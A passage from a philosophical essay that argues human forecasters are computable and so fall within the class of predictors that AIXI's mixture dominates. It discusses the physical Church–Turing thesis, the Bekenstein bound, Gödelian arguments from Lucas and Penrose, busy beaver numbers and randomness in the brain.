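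This reply also covers much behaviour that isn't rule-following. Suppose Anna forecasts rain by feel and can't explain how. If she has finitely many distinguishable states, and her present state and current observation together determine her next state and the probability she gives, then a table reproduces her behaviour as well as it reproduces the clerk's. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether a person has finitely many states, and on whether anything besides those states and the person's observations, such as chance, affects what the person does next.

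Kurt Gödel thought Turing was wrong to assume that the mind has a finite number of distinguishable states. He wrote that the mind in use is "not static, but constantly developing", so the number of states might grow without limit. Turing never claimed to have disproved this. He called all arguments for his thesis appeals to intuition, and later wrote that propaganda suited a closely related claim better than proof.

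Church, Post and others defined calculation in very different ways, yet their definitions all pick out the same functions. This agreement is usually cited as further evidence for the Church-Turing thesis. But they were all trying to define what a person can calculate by rote, so their agreement is not evidence about what a brain, or any other physical system, can do.

### From clerks to physical systems

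The physicist David Deutsch proposed a thesis about matter. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), he put forward the principle that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He pointed out that Turing's own machine fails this test if classical physics is true. The states of a classical system form a continuum, and there are only countably many inputs that one can write on a tape. Most later writers therefore ask for less than perfection. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three versions:

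| Version | What it claims | Does premise 1 follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing computable | Only if the brain is a computing system |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy | Yes, if the accuracy carries over to the probabilities a person states |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can answer every question about the behaviour of any physical system | Yes, but this is far more than the argument needs |

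The super-bold version covers questions about the whole of the future, such as whether the planets will stay within some fixed distance of each other forever. A Turing machine might be able to predict where each planet will be on any given date, but not whether they will always stay within that distance. Even a universal Turing machine, if counted as a physical system, violates the super-bold version, because no program can compute for every input whether it will halt. These questions don't matter for H, because we only need to compute the probability that Anna gives tomorrow, after a finite history, and not whether she will ever change her mind about something.

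The modest version implies premise 1 only when combined with computationalism. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini observes in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007) that the modest thesis leaves open whether the solar system, the weather or the brain computes anything. If the thesis is true, it shows only that a brain that computes is not a *hypercomputer*, a machine that computes functions no Turing machine can.

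That leaves the bold version as the direct route. Piccinini thinks it would be a Pyrrhic victory for computationalists, since a thesis that applies equally to brains and puddles explains nothing specific to minds. This is not a drawback for the inclusion argument, which isn't meant to explain minds.

The best evidence for the bold version is that known physics seems to satisfy it. In the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter said that the standard model of particle physics and general relativity describe virtually everything and are "in a sense, computable theories", though very hard to compute. He took this as a strong indication that the universe is computable. Quantum effects in the brain wouldn't obviously change this, because Deutsch showed that his universal quantum computer computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine. A quantum computer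 may be much faster at some tasks, but speed doesn't matter here because AIXI has unlimited time.

Brains also differ from clerks in doing many things at once. In 1980, Turing's student Robin Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a machine moving in discrete steps does, however many of its parts work simultaneously. He started from axioms expressing the assumptions that a machine's parts can't be arbitrarily small, that signals can't travel arbitrarily fast, and that each change depends only on what is nearby. He said the proof doesn't extend to continuous machines.

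Physics leaves some room for exceptions. Copeland and Shagrir describe a machine that would exploit general relativity. An observer writes "never halts" in an answer box, then sends a program to a second computer that runs it without limit. Near a suitable rotating black hole, the second computer could run forever while only one hour passes for the observer. If the program ever stops, the second computer sends a signal and the observer changes the answer. After the hour, the box contains the right answer to the halting problem for that program. Critics object that the signal might arrive with enough energy to destroy the observer, and that an endless computation may need endless memory. Defenders have proposed answers to both objections, so Copeland and Shagrir treat all three physical theses as open empirical hypotheses.

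I doubt any of this happens in a brain. Piccinini also sees little reason to believe that small, ordinary objects like neural mechanisms have access to exotic spacetimes. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, he adds that a process should count against the thesis only if a finite observer could use it to obtain the values they want, and that the proposed counterexamples haven't met this condition. The possibilities more relevant to brains are true randomness, quantities that take arbitrary real values, and Roger Penrose's controversial idea that mathematical insight is uncomputable.

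### How many states can a brain have?

Gödel's worry about an endlessly developing mind has a physical answer if the mind depends on a brain of limited size. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the information that a region of space can contain. For a system of total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, it is

$$I\;\le\;\frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

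where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. A brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms, which we convert to energy by E = *mc*², and would fit in a sphere of radius 6.7 centimetres if we moulded it into one. The limit then comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, so the brain has at most about 2^(2.6 × 10⁴²) distinguishable states.

This limit is far more than a forecaster needs, since it would cover every detail of every particle in the brain, and nearly all of that detail must be irrelevant to tomorrow's forecast. It also matters little where the brain ends and the rest of the person begins, because allowing 100 kilograms in a sphere one metre in radius only raises the limit to about 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits, which is still finite. A mind in a bounded body can keep developing all its life, but it can't pass through more distinguishable states than the body has.

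A system with finitely many states is a *finite-state machine*, which is less powerful than a Turing machine because it has no endless tape to write on. Suppose somebody reads out a series of opening and closing brackets and asks you whether they balance. You have to remember how many are still open. A Turing machine can do this for a series of any length because it can always use more tape. A finite-state machine eventually has more possible counts to distinguish than it has states, so two different counts must put it in the same state, and from then on it can't tell them apart. The same is true of a bounded brain working without notes.

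Having paper to write on brings a person closer to a Turing machine. Turing remarked in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. But this requires an unlimited supply of paper, so actual people fall short of it. This limit supports premise 1, because a Turing machine can simulate any finite-state machine by storing that machine's transition table on its tape. If a person is a finite-state machine, then the person is computable, and simulating them doesn't require a Turing machine's full power.

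The Bekenstein limit answers Gödel's objection by limiting the information in a brain, but it doesn't by itself prove that H is computable. It restricts the number of states without specifying how one leads to another. If the next state depends on chance, the transition table has to contain probabilities, and even a finite table can contain an uncomputable number.

### Any finite record is computable

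A much simpler way to get a program that agrees with a person is to store the person's answers in it. Suppose that Anna gives a whole-number percentage for rain every morning for 80 years, which is 29,220 forecasts. A program that printed a list of these forecasts in order would agree with her every day, even if she had consulted a halting oracle for each one.

The same trick works for what she *would* have said, as long as we limit the number of days. For 100 days of rain or no rain, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible histories that might precede one of her forecasts, or about 10³⁰. A table with an entry for each would be enormous, but it's finite and therefore computable. After the last day, the program can output 1/2 forever. So no behaviour over a human lifetime could show that a person is uncomputable. The term can apply only if we imagine the person answering questions without end.

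Scott Aaronson makes a similar point about conversation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Only finitely many conversations of a given length are possible, so a giant lookup table could in principle store a good reply for every point in each one and pass as human. So anyone who thinks that no machine could converse like a person must be making a claim about resources, such as that any program able to do it would be impossibly large or slow.

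AIXI doesn't limit a program's running time, so only its length matters for the inclusion argument. Each of Anna's forecasts is one of 101 whole-number percentages and takes about 6.7 bits to record, so the full list over 80 years takes about 195,000 bits. By the dominance proof, M's regret against her over those years is at most 195,000 bits plus a constant. This bound requires no assumptions about her brain, but it is worthless because a tiny program that assigns probability 1/2 every day has a total loss of only 29,220 bits. M's total loss therefore can't exceed 29,220 bits plus a small constant, regardless of what Anna forecasts.

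Suppose Anna averages 0.7 bits of loss per day. Over her lifetime of 29,220 days, she loses about 8,800 fewer bits (0.3 × 29,220) than she would by always saying 1/2. A program for Anna improves the guarantee we already had for M's performance on her rain forecasts only if it is shorter than this. The shorter the program is, the closer M's performance must come to hers.

Real people predict much more than rain, so a longer program can save enough bits to justify its length. But the Bekenstein figure is clearly too large to be useful here. Even if 2.6 × 10⁴² bits and the laws of physics were enough to specify Anna completely, a regret of that size would allow M to predict badly for her whole life and long after. Premise 1 is nearly trivial if it requires only that a program exist. It becomes a substantive claim about a person only if it also requires the program to be short compared with what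 the person can predict.

### Computable behaviour without computation in the head

A Turing machine can calculate where a planet will be next year, but most people wouldn't say that the planet is computing. Piccinini thinks brains might also be mechanisms that don't compute. Neuroscientists could then explain what brains do without mentioning computation, as he believes much of the best theoretical work already does. If brains don't compute, computationalism is false, but H may still be computable. The program for H would then describe what Anna's brain does in the same way that an astronomer's program describes how the planets move.

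John Searle famously argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but he also thought the answer to whether a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain was "demonstrably 'Yes'". Copeland accepts neither Searle's certainty nor his reason for it. Searle appealed to Church's thesis, which he took to cover anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. Church's actual thesis concerns calculation by rote, and it can't establish that a brain does anything of that kind.

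It is a mistake to infer from the Church–Turing thesis, and the assumption that people are mechanisms, that a Turing machine can simulate the mind. Piccinini credits Copeland with naming this mistake the *Church–Turing fallacy*. The forum commenter's remark that humans are Turing machines avoids the fallacy only if the remark rests on physics or on the kind of finiteness argument given above.

### Objections from biology and complex systems

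Some biologists and philosophers deny that a program could capture a mind, and their arguments look at first like arguments against premise 1.

*Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (Jaeger et al., 2024) makes one of the more careful arguments that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational. It argues that an algorithm works on a problem somebody has already defined, whereas a living thing, because it must keep itself alive, has to pick out what matters from a world with no fixed list of relevant features before it can apply any rule of inference. The paper calls this ability *relevance realisation*, attributes it to every organism from bacteria to people, and argues that no formal treatment can capture it completely.

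Suppose Anna notices that her neighbour's knee aches before storms, and starts to take it into account. Nobody listing weather indicators in advance would have included the knee. I think Jaeger and colleagues are right that this is a problem for anyone who wants to explain Anna as a procedure working through a list. But it isn't yet a problem for H, because a program that simulated Anna at the level of her cells or molecules would need no list of relevant features, just as her cells need none. It would take in the same sights and sounds, and the knee would become relevant to the simulated Anna when it became relevant to the real one.

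Such a program is impossible only if the matter in an organism behaves in a way that no computation can approximate. Jaeger and colleagues' language could suggest this, since a process truly "beyond formalisation" might have no computable description at any level. But their argument is about how organisms make sense of their surroundings, and I can't see how it implies that the chemistry of organisms is uncomputable. It counts against computationalism but does not refute premise 1.

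In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form a computer could run. In their account, a complex system's kinds of parts and the ways they interact can change over time, energy constantly flows through the system, and its behaviour depends heavily on context. Past statistics are therefore a poor guide to its future, and no set of equations stays adequate for long.

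Even if all of that is correct, it concerns only what people can write down, fit to data and solve. M includes every program in its class, whether or not anyone could find or recognise it. Similarly, nobody will ever forecast a particular afternoon's rain a year ahead, because the smallest error in today's measurements grows until it makes the forecast useless, but that is no reason to think that the physics of air is uncomputable. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no model *exists*, and difficulties of measurement and mathematics don't show that. Their argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to build H. It may also be a reason to expect K(H) to be large, if the peculiarities of a person's brain are hard to summarise.

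### Is the case for a computable mind circular?

Yudkowsky's answer to Dai allowed the universe to be uncomputable, as long as the person's reasoning is computable. A sceptic can reply that we believe the person's reasoning is computable mostly because brains are physical and physics seems to be computable, and that we have no separate evidence about the mind. If we suppose that the universe is uncomputable, we lose our main reason for thinking that the people in it are computable, so we can't simply keep using premise 1.

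I think this objection is partly right. It would be wholly right if a universe had to be either computable throughout or uncomputable throughout. But a universe could contain a halting oracle near a distant black hole and still have ordinary brains. The evidence that neurons behave computably comes from chemistry and physics at the scale of neurons, so discovering something uncomputable elsewhere would not undermine it. Turing's argument relies instead on what a person can tell apart at a glance. We can check that without a theory of the whole universe, though the argument does assume that nothing hidden affects the clerk's next move.

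Deutsch insists that his principle is empirical, and that a physical device that computed an uncomputable function would not be paradoxical. Experiments can't test the principle directly, since nobody could try every program and confirm that none of them simulates a given system. But they can support or refute particular theories, each of which is either consistent with the principle or violates it. If a well-tested theory implied that some device solved the halting problem, we could have good reason to believe that it did, much as we trust a pocket calculator because we trust the physics behind its design.

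Future evidence could still favour the sceptic. If uncomputable physics turned up in the ordinary working of nerve cells, Yudkowsky's reply to Dai would no longer work, because the people making the forecasts would themselves be uncomputable.

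## Do Gödel's theorems or busy beaver numbers show that human insight is uncomputable?

Some philosophers and mathematicians think they can refute premise 1 without new discoveries in physics. They argue that what mathematicians can prove shows that no program could do a mathematician's work. The oldest of these arguments rests on two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

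A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough that a program can check whether a given text is a valid proof. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers. Another program can then go through all possible texts in order of length, check each one, and print every statement that has a proof. Each formal system therefore corresponds to a Turing machine that prints its theorems, so a result about axioms might have implications for minds and machines.

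A system is consistent if it never contains proofs of both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first theorem is that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statement about whole numbers undecided, with no proof of the statement and no proof of its negation. (Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser later removed.)

The halting problem gives a quick proof of a similar result. Suppose that every theorem of a system F is true, and that whenever a program runs forever, F contains a proof that it does. Then we could find out whether any program stops by running it while searching through F's proofs. Either the program would stop or we would find a proof that it never does. But no procedure can decide this for every program, so if all of F's theorems are true, some program runs forever and F contains no proof that it does.

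Gödel used numbers as codes for statements and proofs to construct a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly if F contains no proof of G. If F did contain a proof of G, we could verify this by calculation inside F. That would also prove the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

We can also carry out that last argument inside F, so F contains a proof of "if F is consistent, then G". If F also contained a proof of its own consistency, it would contain a proof of G, which is impossible if F is consistent. So a consistent system with enough arithmetic contains no proof of its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

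### Lucas's argument and the step that fails

The philosopher John Lucas thought these theorems showed that minds are not machines. His argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that a person can prove. The machine corresponds to a formal system F.
2. F has a Gödel statement G, which the machine never produces.
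3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the person can prove something that the machine can't produce, which contradicts the supposition.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine matches the person.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He argued that whatever algorithm mathematicians might be using to judge mathematical truth, anyone who understood it could see the truth of a statement that the algorithm could not establish.

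Most critics reject step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows the person only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too, so the person has not yet proved anything the machine cannot. To prove G itself, the person must know that F is consistent, but F is supposed to describe everything the person can prove about arithmetic. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 against Ernest Nagel and James Newman's earlier version of the argument.

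An argument that human insight is uncomputable assumes its conclusion if it starts by granting that people can tell whether any formal system is consistent. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) takes Peano arithmetic and adds the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, as an axiom. The enlarged system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, so a person with this ability could settle the hypothesis just by considering the system. They could do the same for any claim that a program runs forever, which would make them a halting oracle, and no Turing machine can be one.

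Lucas knew that people contradict themselves. He compared their contradictions to a machine's malfunctions, because a person who notices a contradiction gives up one side of it, whereas one can prove anything in an inconsistent system. But this shows only that people try to be consistent. Gottlob Frege, for example, thought his axioms for arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. A program can also withdraw a statement when it runs into a contradiction, so doing this doesn't distinguish people from machines.

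### What follows from Gödel's theorems

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole-number equations that no humanly conceivable proof can settle, though both could be true.

His reasoning concerns an idealised person who proves only true statements. If a machine produces exactly the statements this person can prove, then by the first theorem it misses some true statement, so the person can't prove that statement either. They also can't prove its negation, which is false, so no human proof can settle the statement. There are no such statements only if no machine matches the person.

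Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is beyond it, but he didn't claim to have proved either. He saw that his theorems allow for a machine that matches us exactly, though we couldn't know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct.

Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), an influential reply to Lucas. He argued that the theorems show at most that a person who is a Turing machine can't find out which one they are.

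Koellner puts this debate on a precise footing. He writes down axioms for what an idealised mind can prove. It can prove every truth of logic and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, it can draw any conclusion that follows from what it has proved, everything it proves is true, and whenever it can prove something, it can prove that it can. He makes the axioms deliberately generous to Lucas and Penrose, so that if their conclusion doesn't follow even from these, the failure is more telling. Gödel's either-or claim becomes a theorem. Results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson then determine which claims about machines are compatible with the axioms:

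| Claim | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine produces exactly what the idealised mind can prove | Yes |
| The idealised mind knows that some Turing machine does this | Yes |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the idealised mind knows to be its match | No |

The last row doesn't imply the others. You can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. In the same way, the idealised mind could know that it is a Turing machine without knowing which one. Koellner concludes that no argument from these axioms alone can show that the mind surpasses every machine.

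The inclusion argument requires only a claim like the one in the first row. The regret bound holds even if nobody ever finds the program for H.

Koellner's idealised mind is also very different from Anna's, because it knows logical truths that have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Even if somebody proved that such a mind surpasses every machine, that wouldn't show that Anna does, with her bounded brain and limited time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* records objections to the idealisations in Lucas's own argument.

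### Penrose's revised argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose stated the first result of his argument more carefully, as the claim that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truths. An algorithm is sound if everything it yields is true. The claim is compatible with mathematicians using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that we cannot know is sound.

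Penrose tried to close both gaps. Because mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, he considered only what they can in principle establish beyond doubt. He also thought natural selection was unlikely to have given us a sound algorithm too complicated for us to recognise, since proving difficult theorems didn't help our ancestors survive. And he argued that if engineers built a robot that learned mathematics as well as we do, they would know the procedures they had started it with.

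These arguments are about plausibility and only partly close the gaps. General abilities that helped our ancestors in other ways might also help us prove theorems. The engineers might know every line of the robot's code and still be unable to tell whether the robot will someday accept a falsehood.

The same book contains a new argument, which avoids the need to inspect the algorithm. With Anna as the mathematician, it runs like this.

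1. Suppose that Anna's mathematical reasoning is exactly the formal system F.
2. Anna knows that whatever she can establish beyond doubt is true. So, if she is F, every theorem of F is true.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "Anna is F". On the supposition that she is F, this axiom is true too, so every theorem of F′ is true and F′ is consistent.
4. The Gödel statement of F′ is therefore true, and F′ contains no proof of it.
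5. But Anna has just worked out that this statement is true, using only her own reasoning and the supposition that she is F. Whatever she can work out in that way must have a proof in F′. This contradicts step 4, so she is not F.

Anna infers that F is sound from her confidence in her own reasoning, so she doesn't need to examine a long list of axioms and rules. David Chalmers, in his 1995 review of the book, identified this confidence as the problem. A reasoner who is certain of their own soundness can fall into contradiction whether or not they are a machine.

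An example is the sentence "Anna can never establish this sentence beyond doubt." If she did establish it, it would be false, and she is certain that she never establishes falsehoods. So she concludes that she can't establish it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has now established it. This reasoning doesn't assume that Anna is a machine. The contradiction in Penrose's argument may therefore come from step 2 rather than step 1, in which case it can't show whether she is F.

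In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner finds that Penrose's new argument requires notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability themselves, and these notions give rise to paradoxes. He constructs a consistent system for them in which Gödel's either-or claim is again a theorem but Penrose's argument fails. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. A version of Penrose's strategy works in one reasonable theory, but only by relying on a "pathological feature" of that theory.

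Penrose continued to defend his position in replies to critics in 1990 and 1993 and in a lecture at the Gödel centenary in 2006. He separately proposes that the ability comes from quantum physics in the brain. Gödel, too, hoped that a solution to the paradoxes would one day yield a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Most logicians remain unconvinced. Rapaport (2022) observes in *Will AI Succeed?* that no argument for the uncomputability of cognition has won the general acceptance given to the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable.

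### Do people keep settling busy beaver values?

Another argument appeals to what people have actually done. In *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2006), Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues start from Gödel's remark that the mind has a power "converging to infinity" and apply it to the version of Radó's function that counts marks on the tape.

Bringsjord and colleagues use the busy beaver function to argue that people can do something no Turing machine can. People have settled the function's first few values. The key premise is that whenever people have settled the value for *n* states, they can eventually settle the one for *n* + 1. If so, people can eventually settle every value, which no Turing machine can do. Bringsjord and colleagues intended the argument to be "formidable, not conclusive".

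The premise is false if people are computable and never announce a wrong value. Suppose a program prints only correct values of BB(*n*), defined by counting steps. For any *n* whose value it prints, we could build a machine that runs the program until it prints BB(*n*), then counts off that many steps and halts. This machine runs for more than BB(*n*) steps, so it must have more than *n* states. But it needs only a fixed number of states to run the program, plus roughly log₂ *n* states to write down *n*. For large enough *n*, the total is less than *n*, which is a contradiction. So the program must stop producing values at some *n* not far above the number of states needed to run it.

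The same holds for a whole civilisation if some program reproduces it. We could accept Bringsjord's premise only if we already doubted that people are computable, so the premise needs independent evidence.

People have proved busy beaver values that once seemed out of reach. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of BB(4) = 107 in 1983. In 1990, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5), but the online collaboration proved it in 2024.

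Their method is less encouraging for the argument. Blanchard and colleagues relied mainly on *deciders*, programs that each recognise a large family of machines that never halt. Every decider failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Inventing the deciders and handling the thirteen exceptions took ingenuity, but the result is a finite text that a laptop can check in about 13 hours.

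A program could have found the value of BB(5) without any ingenuity, given enough time. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a formal system in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all ordinary mathematics. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, one could formalise every technique in the BB(5) proof in ZF. So a program that lists all ZF proofs would eventually print every busy beaver value that people have settled. To outdo this program, people would have to settle a value that has no proof in ZF, which they haven't yet done.

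### Six states, and the limits of set theory

Six-state machines are already much harder. Even without redundant ones, there are about 33 billion to consider. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, reports that contributors reduced the number of unsolved machines from 1,314 to 1,214 in February 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 unsolved machines as of 30 October, counting equivalent machines once.

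We can learn little from progress on the easier cases about those that may remain at the end. In June 2024, contributors identified a machine called Antihydra, whose behaviour comes down to a simple sequence of numbers that begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Each even number n is followed by 3n/2, and each odd n by (3n − 1)/2. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

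That will almost certainly never happen. If odd and even numbers turn up about as irregularly as coin tosses, the chance is around 10^(−224,000,000). But nobody has proved that it won't happen. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which also concerns repeatedly applying a simple rule to whole numbers and has been unsolved for decades. Blanchard and colleagues predict, "perpetuating a long standing tradition", that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). Earlier predictions in that tradition turned out to be wrong, but they can point to a concrete obstacle for this one.

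BusyBeaverWiki's contributors also report growing help from AI with the last thousand or so six-state machines. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), an October article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built on the Gemini language model. The system found compact rules for the behaviour of 11 machines that nobody had documented before, and proved the rules correct in a proof checker. It is still unknown whether those machines halt. Because a program can find such rules, finding them is not a sign of uncomputable insight.

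One can build a larger machine that goes through all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF can't prove this. ZF therefore can't establish the value of BB(*n*) for machines of this size or larger.

In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF cannot determine, using 7,910 states. Stefan O'Rear reduced this to 748 the same month, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four further improvements in October 2026, made with help from ChatGPT and Claude, lowered it to 215. The smallest n for which ZF cannot settle BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZF fails to settle BB(20). After the discovery of a new six-state record holder in 2025,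 he wrote in a comment on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to lower his estimate.

People can go beyond ZF by adopting stronger axioms. Gödel pointed out that one can prove a system's consistency in a stronger system, then prove that system's consistency in a still stronger one, and so on. Bringsjord could say that we use insight to decide which new axioms to accept. But a program can also use any particular axioms that people write down. And a value of BB(216) derived from a new axiom would be only as certain as the axiom, so people would argue about whether it was really settled.

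Yudkowsky expected humans to stop finding new busy beaver numbers early. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), he imagined humanity's descendants growing without limit in infinite space and time, and asked what was the largest busy beaver number they would ever agree on. He guessed 15, or "maybe even as large as 20", and surely not 100. He reasoned that a machine with fewer than 100 states could encode a civilisation with similar origins and equal power, and that a civilisation can't determine the busy beaver number for machines larger than the one that would produce it. He offered this as a guess, and it is a bold one because it assumes that a whole civilisation fits into such a small machine. Still, five values have been settled in more than sixty years, which fits his view at least as well as Bringsjord's.

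### Does undecidable physics call for non-algorithmic understanding?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) apply the argument from Gödel to physics in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system whose axioms should allow space and time themselves to be calculated. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, there are truths it can't prove. They conclude that parts of reality are accessible only through "non-algorithmic understanding", and that the universe can't be a computer simulation.

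They propose adding to the theory a source of truths that no program could list. They also cite physics problems that no algorithm can solve in general, such as determining whether an arbitrary quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy levels, or whether a system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they have confused what we can prove about a process with what it takes to run it. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down, yet any laptop can compute the next step. A universe would be impossible to simulate only if its next state depended on the answer to an undecidable question.

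The same distinction separates the bold physical Church-Turing thesis from the super-bold one, and it answers the main inference. Redden's argument is weaker when he cites the Church-Turing thesis to explain why nobody has shown any hypercomputer to be physically possible, since that thesis is about people following rules rather than physical devices.

The paper also misstates one of its supporting theorems. Gregory Chaitin proved that, for a given formal system, there is a length L such that the system can't prove of any particular string that its shortest program is longer than L. Faizal and colleagues take this to mean that the system can't decide any sentence whose shortest program exceeds a certain length. But a sentence stating that a random billion-digit number equals itself is trivial to prove, and using a longer random number can make the sentence as complex as you like.

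Faizal and colleagues offer no new evidence about human minds. They rely on the Lucas-Penrose argument to show that people can grasp truths beyond formal proof, so the problem with step 3 also affects their conclusion about human understanding.

### What an uncomputable insight would need to do

If Lucas and Penrose are right, and Anna can see mathematical truths that no program could produce, then H may be missing from M, and the dominance proof would no longer apply to her. That alone wouldn't make her a better forecaster than M.

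She would have to keep finding new answers by insight forever. If she stopped, a program could store the finite list of those answers along with the rest of her method, and M's regret against her would again have a fixed limit.

The answers would also have to be reliable. If Anna gives a wrong answer a probability of 1, her log loss is infinite. If she hedges, she needs to know how much to trust her insight. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky whose flashes reveal which programs halt. Someone without the relevant mathematical ability couldn't tell from looking at the light that its answers were true. They would have to be born trusting it, and it would have to happen to be right. The same is true of a feeling of mathematical certainty if nothing else supports it.

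Even an endless supply of reliable answers would not help Anna predict anything if nothing she observes depends on them. Suppose she knows for certain that Antihydra never halts. If someone runs it in front of her and asks before each step whether it is about to halt, she will say "no" every time and be right. But a program that simulates Antihydra will do just as well, and the machine's table of rules fits in less than 56 bits. M's total loss on these questions is therefore at most 56 bits plus the length of a simulator, however long the run. Similarly, if Anna sees that ZF is consistent, she can confidently predict that nobody will ever find a contradiction in it, but a short program can make the same prediction every day.

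The same is true whenever a computable process produces everything Anna observes. No forecaster can expect a lower total loss than one who uses the true probabilities, μ. These probabilities belong to M's class, so by dominance M's regret against them is at most K(μ) bits. So even with a perfect halting oracle in her head, Anna could expect to gain at most K(μ) bits on M over her whole life. Her expected lead could keep growing only if the world were uncomputable too, and its uncomputable part showed up in what she observes.

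## Could randomness or unknowable physics in the brain break the inclusion?

Premise 1 requires a program that computes the probability Anna would give after any history, which assumes that there is a single such probability for each history. But real people don't always give the same answer in exactly the same situation. Anna might say 60% one time and 80% another because a few nerve cells happened to fire differently. In that case, no function from histories to probabilities describes her exactly. Physics might also involve probabilities that no program can compute, or events that have no probability at all.

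### Coin tosses in the head

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues asked whether a random device lets a machine do anything that an ordinary one can't. Their machine reads an endless tape of random bits, each 1 with probability *p*, and prints symbols as it goes.

A machine that copies its random tape will, with probability one, print a sequence that no program can produce, because there are only countably many computable sequences and each has probability zero. "Computability by Probabilistic Machines" therefore studies which sets of symbols a machine can print dependably, and it gives two definitions. Under the weaker one, the machine has a better than even chance of eventually printing each member of the set, and no better than an even chance of printing anything else. Under the stronger one, it has a nonzero chance of printing exactly that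 set. The paper proves that the two definitions pick out the same sets, and that an ordinary Turing machine can print each of these sets if *p*, the probability that a given symbol on the random tape is 1, is computable.

Under the weaker definition, an ordinary machine can match the random one. It goes through all possible strings of coin tosses, runs the random machine on each, and adds up the probabilities of the strings that make the random machine print a given symbol. Once the total passes 1/2, the ordinary machine prints that symbol too.

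In *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on this work, Phillips objects that the result seems to be nonsense, since the tosses themselves are almost certainly uncomputable. They are, but nobody can use them to obtain a *particular* uncomputable sequence, such as the list of which programs halt, because the copying machine produces a different sequence each time it runs.

### Averaging Anna over her noise

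The theorem is about symbols on a tape, so we still have to turn a wavering person into a predictor. Let *r* stand for all the random events in Anna's head. Once we fix *r*, she is an ordinary predictor, H*ᵣ*. We can then average over *r* the probabilities that she gives to a whole sequence *x*:

$$\bar H(x)=\mathbb{E}_r\,[H_r(x)]$$

If the noise has computable odds and a program can simulate Anna for any given noise, another program can approximate this average from below, so the averaged predictor is in M's class. It also does at least as well as Anna does on average:

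$$-\log_2 \mathbb{E}_r\,[H_r(x)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_r\,[-\log_2 H_r(x)]$$

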